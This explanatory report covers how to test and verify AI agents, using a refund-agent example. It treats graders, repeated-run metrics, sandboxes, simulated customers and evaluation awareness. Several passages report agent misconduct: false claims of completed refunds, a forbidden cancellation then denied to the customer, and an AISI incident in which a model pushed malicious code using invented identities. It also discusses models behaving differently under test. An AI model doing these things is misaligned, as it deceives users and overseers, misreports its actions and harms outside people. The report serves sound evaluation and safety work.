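# Building testing and verification tools for autonomous AI agents: design, evaluation and investment under uncertainty

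## What it means to test and verify an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model works through a task over many steps, calling software tools and changing things in the world. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move money. Organisations use testing and verification to find out whether an agent does what it should, how often it fails, and which failures they can rule out. Software engineers have tested and verified programs for decades, but many of their methods suit programs that always give the same output for the same input. An agent may behave differently each time it gets the same task, so passing a test once doesn't guarantee that it will pass again.

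For example, an online retailer might want an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a pair of headphones arrived broken, the agent checks who the customer is, looks up the order, compares it with the refund policy and pays the refund if one is due.

### The parts of an agent

The language model at the centre only takes in text and produces text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) points out that it has no memory from one call to the next and no ability to act on its own. The *scaffold*, which many authors call the "harness", is the software that supplies both. It sends the model its instructions and the conversation so far, carries out any tool call in the reply, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the agent finishes or runs out of time. The *tools* are the functions that the model can call through the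 scaffold. The refund agent has one each for checking identity, looking up orders and paying. The *environment* is whatever the tools act on, here the order database and the payment system, together with the customer.

A fault in any of these parts can send a refund to the wrong person. For example, if the scaffold drops old messages to save space, the model's input may no longer include a failed identity check. That is a reason to test the whole system, though researchers disagree about how much the scaffold matters.

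*The Harness Is the Model* (Huyut, 2026), by a researcher at a Turkish bank, reports the closest experiment to the refund agent. Huyut tested four language models in five scaffolds each, using the same 156 cases in a simulated bank with written rules on identity checks, refunds and loans. When a second copy of the model reviewed each action, one model handled 93.6% of cases correctly, the highest of the four models. When the agent had to search for the bank's policy instead of having it in its instructions, the same model scored 82.1%, the lowest of the four. Another model's scores differed by at most 1.9 points across the five scaffolds. The difference in scaffold effects between models was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so the pattern is only suggestive.

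In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) object that most studies in this literature run each combination of model and scaffold only once, and so cannot separate the effect of a new scaffold from the effect of trying again. They ran seven models in three commercial or open-source coding scaffolds, then repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning with the same scaffold. No scaffold performed best with every model. These results make it harder to interpret gaps like the one in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on a coding benchmark in one scaffold and 55.4% in another.

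Yet Liu and Han also found large differences in particular pairings. One scaffold trailed its two rivals by 8 to 9 points with one model, but led one of those rivals by 14 points with a different model. The two studies therefore agree more than they seem to, since Huyut's averages also span only 4.8 points. The choice of scaffold matters little when averaged over models, but it can matter a good deal in a given pairing, and the average doesn't show which one. The retailer deploys one pairing, so it has to test that one. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) likewise recommends trying each model in several scaffolds when comparing models, but treating the scaffold as part of the system when assessing a deployed one.

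The instructions count as part of the system too. Wiedmann and colleagues varied five aspects of an agent's set-up on scientific tasks. In their main experiments, the information the agent got about the task affected its score more than model size did. Rewriting an agent's refund policy may therefore require new tests as much as changing its model does.

### One test from start to finish

A test begins with a *task*, which consists of a starting situation, a request, and criteria for success. Suppose a database holds an order for $60 headphones, delivered twelve days ago, and the policy allows refunds within thirty days once the customer has passed an identity check. The test software loads a fresh copy of this database and starts the agent. A second language model plays the customer, using a script that includes the correct postcode.

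The agent's attempt is a *run*. The agent asks for the postcode, calls the identity tool, looks up the order, calls the payment tool for $60 and tells the customer that the money is on its way. The test software records every message, tool call and result in order, and this record is the *trajectory*. The state of the database when the run ends is the *final state*. It should contain exactly one new refund, of $60, against the right order. A *grader* then compares the final state and the trajectory with the criteria and returns a pass or a fail. The grader may be a program, a person or a language model. A language model used this way is called an LLM judge.

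One task can have several graders. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by engineers at Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a similar refund test. One program checks the database for a processed refund. Another check uses the tool calls to confirm that the agent verified the customer's identity and paid no more than $100. A language model assesses whether the agent explained the outcome clearly, which a simple program would struggle to judge.

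### Where checks for ordinary software fall short

To test a conventional refund function, a programmer writes down an input and the expected output, then runs the function once. If the test passes today, it should pass tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or the data.

An agent may pass a test on one run and fail the same test on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times over the same 500 tasks without changing anything, and collected 60,000 trajectories. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between an agent's best and worst rounds. Setting the "temperature" to zero, which should make the model always pick the likeliest next piece of text, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the grouping of requests on the servers still differ between runs. Trajectories often split within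 the first few percent of their length, and small early differences grew into different approaches to the problem. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt but only 15.5% on all of five attempts. A single pass by the refund agent therefore shows that it *can* handle the broken headphones, but estimating how often it will do so requires repeated runs and a measure of reliability.

The expected output is a problem as well, since several routes may be right. The refund agent can look up the order before it asks for the postcode or afterwards. Anthropic's engineers advise against insisting on a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers of a test did not think of. In their example, Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking test by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. (Whether an airline would be equally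 pleased is another matter.)

But a grader that checks only the result passes many runs that violate the required process. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute over a bank payment. Only one gives the customer a notice that US rules require in that case, yet the bank's records look identical. Across seven models and 120 customer-service tasks, 69.3% of runs reached the right result, but only 13.8% also followed the required process. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found procedural violations in 27% to 78% of apparent successes, depending on the model and on whether the task came from a shop or an airline. Both teams relied partly on an LLM judge to spot violations, and both failed a run for a single violation, so a more lenient rule would fail fewer runs.

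The two pieces of advice are compatible once the organisation has decided which steps are themselves requirements. If the refund agent pays before checking identity, the run should fail, even if the customer turns out to be genuine. The grade should not depend on when the agent looks up the order. Anthropic's own refund example follows this approach by requiring an identity check, despite the warnings about fixed sequences.

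The agent's closing message is the least trustworthy evidence. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) searched 9,876 customer-service trajectories for runs in which the agent announced a refund or booking that the database did not contain. These false announcements made up 45% of failures in the airline tests, 47% in the retail tests and 3% in the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could check the state independently. They occurred in about 6% of all runs across the three sets of tests, including successful runs.

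Huyut found the reverse error in 26% of the runs that broke a rule: the agent carried out a forbidden action and then denied it to the customer. Typically it cancelled a loan after the fourteen-day limit and, when the customer pressed for an exception, replied that the limit had passed and it could not cancel. The customer's second message came from a fixed script that assumed a refusal, which may have invited the denial, and Huyut treats the figure as approximate. Still, a supervisor reading those conversations would have marked them as correct refusals. The retailer's graders should read the payment records and the log of tool calls, and check the conversation against them.

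### Testing, verification and monitoring

*Testing* samples an agent's behaviour, so it covers only the runs in the test, however good the grader is. If the refund agent passes 196 of 200 runs, the retailer can estimate how it will do on similar requests and study the four failures. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) classes testing as an incomplete method, useful mainly for finding faults.

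*Verification*, in the strict sense, shows that a stated property holds in every run that the stated assumptions allow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, formulates the question as whether π ⊨ φ, meaning whether the agent's plan π, a sequence of actions (a₁, a₂, …, aₙ), satisfies φ, a property in a formal logic. For the refund agent, φ might be "no payment comes before a successful identity check". Anyone can check one recorded run against φ by reading the log. Covering all possible runs requires an argument about the system itself, which is easiest to make about the ordinary code around the model.

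Suppose the payment tool returns an error unless the identity tool has recorded a success for that customer. Then the agent cannot make a payment before the identity check succeeds, whatever text the model produces. This proof assumes that all money leaves through the payment tool and that only the identity tool can write the record. If the agent also has a tool for issuing store credit, money can leave without any check, even though the proof about the payment tool is still correct. The proof also doesn't show whether the refund was due. Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives a formal guarantee for an agent's whole task.

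*Monitoring* means observing the agent in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the term for any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. The report gives several reasons why tests before release cannot replace monitoring. Controlled settings leave out much of what real users do, and some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in use. Monitoring might reveal that customers have begun to ask for refunds on gift cards, a request that no test case contained. Its drawbacks are that failures affect customers before the retailer learns of them, and that live requests come with no correct answers to check the agent's responses against.

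Researchers don't use the words "testing" and "verification" consistently. Leucker and Schallhart follow a definition from the engineering body IEEE that counts testing as a kind of verification, and *Introduction to Runtime Verification* notes that specialists disagree on how runtime verification differs from monitoring. A buyer who hears that an agent is "verified" should therefore ask which property was verified and under what assumptions.

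### The refund agent's figures and the order of the work

The retailer's agent handles 10,000 requests a week. An ordinary failure, such as a wrong amount or a wrongly refused refund, costs $40 to fix. A severe failure, such as showing one customer's address and orders to a stranger, costs $20,000. An automated test run costs $0.50, and a run that a person checks costs $10.

One severe failure thus costs as much as 500 ordinary ones. If the agent makes ordinary mistakes in 1% of requests, the retailer loses $4,000 a week. If it also has a severe failure once in 10,000 requests, the retailer loses another $20,000 a week on average. A thousand automated test runs cost $500 and would contain about ten ordinary mistakes, but there is a 90% chance that they would contain no severe failure. Having people check the same runs would cost $10,000 and might catch grading errors, but it would not make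 a severe failure any more likely to appear.

These figures affect every stage of the work. The retailer first specifies what the agent must do and must never do, since a grader needs these rules to apply. It builds an environment in which the agent can pay imaginary refunds, generates cases to run there, and decides how to grade them. Because outcomes vary, it repeats the runs. Where violations would be too costly or too rare to leave to sampling, it enforces limits in code while the agent works. It then checks the testing tools, for instance by planting a fault in the agent to see whether they find it. It has good grounds for deciding on release only after these checks, and it tests again whenever the model, the instructions or the customers' habits change. The retailer sets the budget last because it depends on what each of the other steps costs and on how many $40 and $20,000 failures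 each is likely to prevent.

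## Setting out what the agent must do and how reliably

The retailer wrote its refund policy for human staff. An employee can follow "Refund damaged goods within thirty days, once you are sure who the customer is" because they can ask a manager what it means. A grader needs a rule that specifies whether the thirty days run from the order or the delivery, what counts as being sure, and which record holds the answer. Anthropic's engineers suggest that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on whether a run passed. By that standard, the requirement is incomplete if two of the retailer's managers would disagree about a refund requested on day thirty and paid on day thirty-one.

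### From a policy to checks

The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a shared set of test tasks for customer-service agents, includes a full policy of this kind for an imaginary shop. The agent must find the customer's account by email, or by name and postcode, even if the customer has already given an account number. It must list the details of a return and get an explicit "yes" before changing anything. Refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent must refuse requests about anyone else's account, and it must transfer the customer to a person if and only if it cannot handle the request itself.

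The retailer can sort its own rules in the same way:

| Kind of requirement | Rule for the refund agent | What the grader checks |
|---|---|---|
| Required outcome | Refund the price paid for a damaged item if the request came within 30 days of delivery | The database contains exactly one new refund, for the right amount, to the original payment method |
| Forbidden action | Never show one customer's data to another, and never refund an item twice | No message contains data from another account, and no unrelated record has changed |
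| Required order | Identity check, then the customer's "yes", then payment | The log shows these three events in this order |
| Hand-over to a person | Pass on requests above $500 and customers who fail the identity check twice, and handle the rest | The log shows a hand-over in those cases and in no others |

The words "and in no others" matter because an agent that handed every request to a person would never break a refund rule, but it would be useless.

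*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) multiplies such checks together. Each check cᵢ returns 1 or 0, and the verdict on a run is V = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₘ, so a single failed check fails the run. The checks cover the final state of the database and, in some tasks, the agent's last message. Li, Ko and colleagues removed tasks whose checks depended on the sequence of tool calls, so that different routes could pass. An agent can therefore pass without ever asking the customer to confirm, a limitation that Yao and colleagues acknowledge in their own benchmark. For the retailer, the required order in the table prevents this.

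An experiment in *τ-bench* shows why the choice of cases matters too. Yao and colleagues took the policy out of GPT-4o's instructions and ran the tasks again. Its success rate in the shop fell only from 61.2% to 56.8%, while its rate at an airline with more arbitrary rules fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the shop tasks, so passing them said little about whether the agent followed the policy. The retailer needs cases in which common sense and the policy disagree, such as a polite, loyal customer who asks one day too late. (It can also write some of its rules in a formal language that software enforces during the run, but a plain sentence and a named record are enough for testing.)

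### A scale of severity

The checks show that a run failed, but not how much the failure matters. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites aviation, where certification rules class failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The rules set a lower permitted probability for each more severe class, and catastrophic failures must occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

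Three classes of fault are enough for the retailer. A minor fault, such as a clumsy explanation, goes into the record but does not fail the run. Ordinary failures, which also include needless hand-overs, cost $40 each. Severe failures, mainly disclosures of a customer's data, cost $20,000 each.

The scale also needs a rule for grading near misses. Suppose the agent reads out an order before the identity check and the customer turns out to be genuine. Nobody is harmed, but the customer is genuine only because the test was scripted that way, and the same behaviour would expose the data to an impostor. The retailer should therefore grade the run as severe. When it converts test results into expected losses, however, it should allow for most real customers being who they say they are.

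### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs of a task. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. *Pass^k*, which Yao and colleagues introduced, is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75% of runs, its pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98%, but its pass^3 is 0.75³ ≈ 42%.

Pass@k suits a programmer who can ask for three solutions and keep one that passes the tests. The refund agent gets one attempt per customer, and a second attempt doesn't undo a payment to the wrong person. The retailer wants all customers with the same problem to get the right answer, and pass^k comes closer to measuring that.

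To estimate these measures, a tester runs each task n times and counts the c successes:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten pairs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the observed 80% would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average because chance variation in the observed rate raises the average of its square and higher powers.

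The average success rate over all tasks is a poor guide to pass^k. Consider three agents that each succeed in 90% of runs:

| Pattern of success | Average | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 90% | 100% | 59% |
| Always on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 90% | 100% | 66% |
| Always on nine tasks in ten, never on the tenth | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If all failures are ordinary ones and the tasks arrive equally often, the three agents cost the retailer the same, since each makes 1,000 mistakes in 10,000 requests. But with the agent in the bottom row, the retailer can find the kind of request that always fails, send it to a person and leave the rest to the agent. It can't do this with the agent in the top row, because any request might fail.

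Real agents show both patterns. Li and colleagues ran each model twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, including refunds and booking changes. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs, and its pass^20, the share of tasks it solved all twenty times, was 47.5%. If it had had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 0.03%, so it must have been dependable on nearly half the tasks and failed mainly on the others. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, succeeded in 57.4% of runs, nine points fewer, but its pass^20 was 17.6%. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time.

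*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what an agent will achieve after training, so a wide gap like Qwen's may not mean that a developer could train the model to use its good solutions more often.

Pass^k is also an average over tasks, so it can hide changes on individual tasks. A new version of the refund agent could improve on damaged goods and get worse on late deliveries, leaving pass^k unchanged. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares versions task by task. Neither measure accounts for the severity of failures. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) points out that the same 50% success rate can come from a steady strategy or from a mixture of full successes and catastrophic failures.

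### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how safety-critical industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making assess their systems, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into measures for agents, each scored from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

*Consistency* means behaving the same way under the same conditions. For outcomes, the formula is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

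where T is the number of tasks and pₜ is the share of runs that succeed on task t. A pass-or-fail result with success probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². If an agent grants the same valid refund in three runs out of five, it scores 0.04 on that task. The three agents in the table above score 0.64, 0.68 and 1.

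An agent that fails every task in every run also scores 1, so the measure is only meaningful alongside the success rate. It is also too high when there are few runs per task. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

The consistency score also covers variation in cost and in the agent's actions. Rabanser and colleagues accept that users may leave out the comparison of actions. The retailer should leave it out because the retailer allows the agent to reach a correct refund in several ways.

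*Robustness* is the success rate under changed conditions divided by the normal success rate, capped at 1. The changes are reworded requests, faults in the tools and new data formats. If the refund agent succeeds in 90% of normal runs and 81% of runs with reworded requests, its robustness to rewording is 0.9.

*Predictability* concerns the agent's stated confidence. Good *calibration* means the agent is right about 80% of the time when it says it is 80% sure. Good *discrimination* means it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. An agent that always says "70%" may be perfectly calibrated and still not help to choose which cases a person should review. The Brier score combines the two: 1 − (1/T) Σ (cₜ − yₜ)², where cₜ is the stated confidence and yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

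*Safety* is narrower here than in everyday use. It covers how often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly:

R_saf = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

The second factor is the average severity across runs with at least one violation. Each run takes the weight of its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide rare disasters. An agent that commits a violation of the highest severity in 1% of runs has a safety score of 0.99. If it scored 0.8 on each of the other three dimensions, its average across all four would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for an agent that never broke a rule. For the retailer, that difference of 0.0025 would represent a hundred severe failures a week, at a cost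 of $2 million.

Reporting safety separately doesn't fully solve the problem. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of runs also scores 0.99, although 400 ordinary failures would cost the retailer only $16,000. The weights are much too close together for this use. The paper instructs its LLM judge to rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, then converts that whole range to the medium weight. Showing a stranger someone's address therefore counts only twice as much as a trivial error, though it costs the retailer 500 times as much. The retailer should count severe failures separately and price them in dollars.

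Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use the same product of probability and severity, and also warn that most failures are benign while a few are catastrophic. They add two dimensions. *Recoverability* is whether someone can detect, stop or reverse a failure, and *governability* is whether people can audit and constrain the system over time. Recoverability is a good reason for the retailer to treat disclosure as a separate class of failure, because the retailer can correct a refund of the wrong amount but can't take back an address that a stranger has seen.

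### What the measurements showed

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web and working with files, and the 26 airline tasks from *τ-bench* left after other researchers found errors in the rest. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further runs, the team reworded the tasks in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. Other runs injected faults into 20% of calls or changed details such as date formats. Agents rated their confidence after finishing, and GPT-4o checked the trajectories for violations.

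Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but the overall reliability score improved moderately on *τ-bench* and barely on GAIA. Calibration and safety improved most clearly, and the most recent models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Sensitivity to rewording varied widely between models.

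Discrimination, or how well a model's confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on *τ-bench* but not on GAIA. Even on *τ-bench*, most models did no better than chance, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The agents also rated their confidence after the task was over, when a refund would already have gone out. The retailer should therefore base hand-overs on facts such as the amount or a failed identity check, not on the agent's stated confidence.

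Most models scored close to the maximum for coping with faults, but the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times before the agent sees an error. With the stated recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, only about 2% of calls end in an error that the agent sees. The high scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent could cope with a real outage of the payment system.

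The study's main finding, that reliability has lagged behind accuracy, should also be interpreted with care. Fault and format robustness make up two-ninths of the overall score and had little room to rise. The study lists as limitations its use of only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and its reliance on an LLM judge for safety. It also set the models' temperature to zero where possible, which may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. With 26 airline tasks, a single task moves the success rate by almost four percentage points. The finding of low consistency is better supported, because Li and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models, on many more tasks and with four times as many runs per task.

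### Whether capability makes reliability measures redundant

A sceptic might say that all this will soon be unnecessary, because developers can simply make agents more capable and reliability will follow. An agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, and it can accurately report complete confidence every time.

Rabanser and colleagues agree that the argument holds for a perfect agent, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to remain so, because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with equal accuracy can also fail differently, one on a fixed set of tasks that its operator can exclude and the other unpredictably.

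The point about equal accuracy is convincing, and the three agents in the table illustrate it. The point about harder benchmarks is less convincing, because a company's refund policy doesn't get harder when a better model comes out. On a fixed job, accuracy may well approach 100%. Severity still matters there, because accuracy alone doesn't show how much a failure costs. At the retailer's volume, an agent that gets 99.99% of requests right fails once a week, and that failure might cost $40 or $20,000.

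### Setting a target

A reliability target follows from how often the agent acts and what its failures cost. If N is the number of requests per week, C the cost of one failure and B the weekly loss that the organisation will accept from failures of that kind, the highest acceptable failure rate is

p = B / (N × C)

Suppose the retailer accepts an expected loss of $4,000 a week from each class of failure. For ordinary failures, p is 4,000 / (10,000 × 40), or 1%. For severe failures, it is 4,000 / (10,000 × 20,000), or 1 in 50,000, about one failure every five weeks. If the volume doubles but the accepted loss stays the same, both rates must halve. A single target of "99% reliable" would meet the requirement for ordinary failures but could allow 500 times too many severe ones.

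The target also needs a scope. Pan and colleagues argue that a reliability claim is meaningful only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet supply the equivalent for agents in general, since an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. The retailer's problem is easier because its agent does one job with three tools, so the retailer can limit its claim to refund requests in the languages it has tested, with the current model, instructions and scaffold.

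How reliable the agent must be depends on whether a person reviews its output before it takes effect. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish assistants, whose output is reviewed, from agents, whose output is the final action. If staff read every message and payment before it went out and caught 90% of severe mistakes, the agent could make one severe mistake in 5,000 requests and the retailer would still meet its limit of 1 in 50,000. Without that review, the agent would have to be ten times as reliable for the same expected loss.

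However, having a person review every request would cost $100,000 a week at $10 a request, far more than the $8,000 in losses that the retailer is willing to accept. Sending only requests above $500 to a person is cheaper and limits the size of a mistaken payment. But it does little to prevent severe failures, because the agent can reveal a customer's address while discussing a $20 order as easily as a $2,000 one. The limit of 1 in 50,000 therefore has to hold across all the conversations that the agent handles alone, however small the refund.

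## Building the environment in which the agent is tested

The retailer can't try out the refund agent on its customers' accounts, so it has to build a separate test environment. A more realistic environment gives a better idea of how the agent will behave in real use, but it also makes the tests slower, more expensive and riskier. Testers therefore work in layers, starting with single parts of the agent and ending with real customers.

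### Testing the parts with a scripted model

Most of the refund agent is ordinary code, and only the model's replies vary. If a tester replaces the model with a *mock*, a stand-in that returns prewritten replies, the rest of the agent becomes as predictable as a conventional program.

*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the carmaker BMW and at Amazon Web Services test agents. The agent's software records its trajectory as a series of *traces*, one for each turn in the conversation. A test passes if its *assertions*, statements about the trace, are all true. One assertion is that the agent passed the customer's new phone number to the tool that updates customer records. Because this assertion concerns the tool call and not the wording of the answer, the same test works in German or Chinese once somebody translates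 the customer's message.

The engineers arrange their tests in a pyramid, with many cheap tests of single components at the base, tests of how the components work together in the middle, and a few tests of the whole agent at the top. Each layer runs only if the one below has passed, so a broken payment tool stops the process before any money is spent on testing the whole agent.

For the refund agent, the mock's first reply might call the payment tool before any identity check. The tool should return an error, and a single run shows whether it does. The real model might take thousands of runs to make the same mistake. A mock can also bring a conversation to a chosen point before the real model takes over. In one BMW test, scripted replies cover the greeting and the vehicle diagnosis, and the real model then has to book an appointment for winter tyres.

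That test comes from the first of two case studies, a prototype that answers drivers' questions. Its tests covered 96% of the statements and branches in the listed code. This figure refers only to ordinary code, since nobody can list all the replies a model might give. For the second agent, which helps engineers trace cloud failures, the team scripted the tools' results instead of setting up accounts with real faults, and checked whether the agent found the planted cause. Kohl and colleagues report that such tests were quick to write and made failures easier to trace, but they call their evidence qualitative and did not compare teams that used such tests with teams that didn't.

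A mocked model costs almost nothing to run, but it can't show how often the real model would give the scripted reply. Mocks can also hide faults between components. If the payment provider changes its error messages and the retailer's mock keeps returning the old ones, the tests will still pass.

### A sandbox that resets and stays closed

The next layer is a *sandbox*, a closed copy of the systems the agent uses. The retailer's sandbox has a working order database, a payment tool that records refunds without sending money, and a simulated customer. Each sandbox run costs $0.50 and uses the real model, so repeated runs can show how often the whole agent fails.

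Every run of a task has to start from the same state. If one run refunds the headphones and the database isn't restored, the agent in the next run should refuse the refund, but the grader will fail it for doing so. Saved notes and files can also carry over. The runs then depend on one another, although pass^k is calculated as if they were separate attempts at the same task. Before each run, the test software should restore the database, clear the agent's memory and set the clock to the same date. If the clock used the real date, the order delivered twelve days ago would pass the thirty-day limit in less than three weeks.

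The sandbox must also keep the agent away from real systems. A thousand runs of the headphones test with a live payment credential would pay out $60,000.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a more serious failure of isolation in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking exercise on simulated networks, which staff ran 122 times across seven models. Staff allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press for approval. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

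The staff had opened the connection on purpose, so no agent broke out of the sandbox. They had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reassess it soon enough. Nobody had set up live monitoring of the runs, so the alarm came from general security monitoring. The incident was also a failure to reset. One agent left public messages and accounts online, which restoring the test machine could not have removed, and agents in other runs found and used them.

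Isolation can also fail by accident. Anthropic reported four such incidents in cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the model to the open internet.

These were hacking tests, which reward an agent for finding ways around obstacles. A refund agent with three tools can reach much less, but the remedies are still worth copying. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI tightened its internet controls and added live monitoring before it resumed most of its testing. Australian government guidance from November 2026, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed shutdowns, and warns against relying on prompts or the model's own safeguards alone. The retailer should keep live credentials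 out of the sandbox and block every outgoing connection except the one to the model provider. Before each batch of runs, the test software can try to reach the real payment system and start the batch only if the attempt fails.

### Simulated customers

Language models that play the customer tend to make the agent's job too easy. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in 165 shop and airline tasks from *τ-bench*, then had 31 simulators play the customers in the same tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest.

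People wrote short messages in 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing the customer. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people. Simulators often gave a name, an email address and an order number all at once, while a person might only ask for help with a return. If the retailer's simulator understated failures by the same ratio, a 1% failure rate in the sandbox would mean about 1.6% with customers. Ordinary failures would then cost about $6,600 a week instead of $4,000.

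The choice of simulator also affects the measured success rate. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, changed only the model that played the customer, and the agent's success rate in the shop tasks ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%. In a separate study with people, they found that simulation could both underestimate and overestimate success. With American participants, the agent solved 30.8% of the tasks it had never solved in simulation, but only 39.0% of those it had solved 60% of the time. Some of this pattern would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each. When tested again, the agent would tend to do better on tasks where it had been unlucky and worse on those where it had been lucky.

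Their finding on dialect doesn't have this problem. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. A retailer whose simulator writes only standard English would miss such a gap.

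An obvious remedy is to instruct the simulator to behave more like a person. Zhou and colleagues tried this on 50 tasks. Some habits became more human, but the simulator's overall likeness score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100, and its results moved further from those with people. More capable models were not reliably better simulators either. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold. (Their own participants were paid to act a part, and may have been more patient than someone who is actually $60 out of pocket.)

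### When the model recognises a test

An unrealistic test may also change how a model behaves, if the model recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called *evaluation awareness*. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an incidental form, in which the model has merely become sensitive to features common in tests, from a strategic form, in which it behaves differently under test because that serves some other objective. The test alone can't distinguish the two forms. The model needn't be certain that it is being tested, since any feature more common in tests than in real use can be enough to change its behaviour. In the retailer's sandbox, this might be a customer called John Doe or a database with only twelve orders.

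More runs reduce the effect of chance but not this bias. Suppose the refund agent skips the identity check in one of every 1,000 real conversations, but never in a conversation that looks like a test. The retailer could spend $5,000 on 10,000 sandbox runs and find no skipped checks, while the agent would skip the check about ten times a week in use.

Conversely, a model can behave worse because it believes its surroundings are fictional. To investigate this possibility after the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI replayed the scenario in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. However, it also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They therefore advise testers to treat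 bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If the refund agent reveals an address after reasoning that the customer is fictional, the retailer should still record a severe failure.

### Making tests more realistic

Several experiments on realism use Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool in which one model, the *auditor*, creates situations for another, the *target*. *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism classifier, a model that checks each of the auditor's moves and sends implausible ones back for rewriting before the target receives them. It also rewrote the scenario instructions to include details such as specific names and places. It measured awareness by how often the target stated in its reasoning that it was in a test. On Claude models, the median reduction in this measure was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new instructions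 alone and 47.3% with both.

Most target models misbehaved about as often as before. Several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative, but the transcripts suggested that some models had missed the opportunities for misconduct, which the researchers had made harder to notice.

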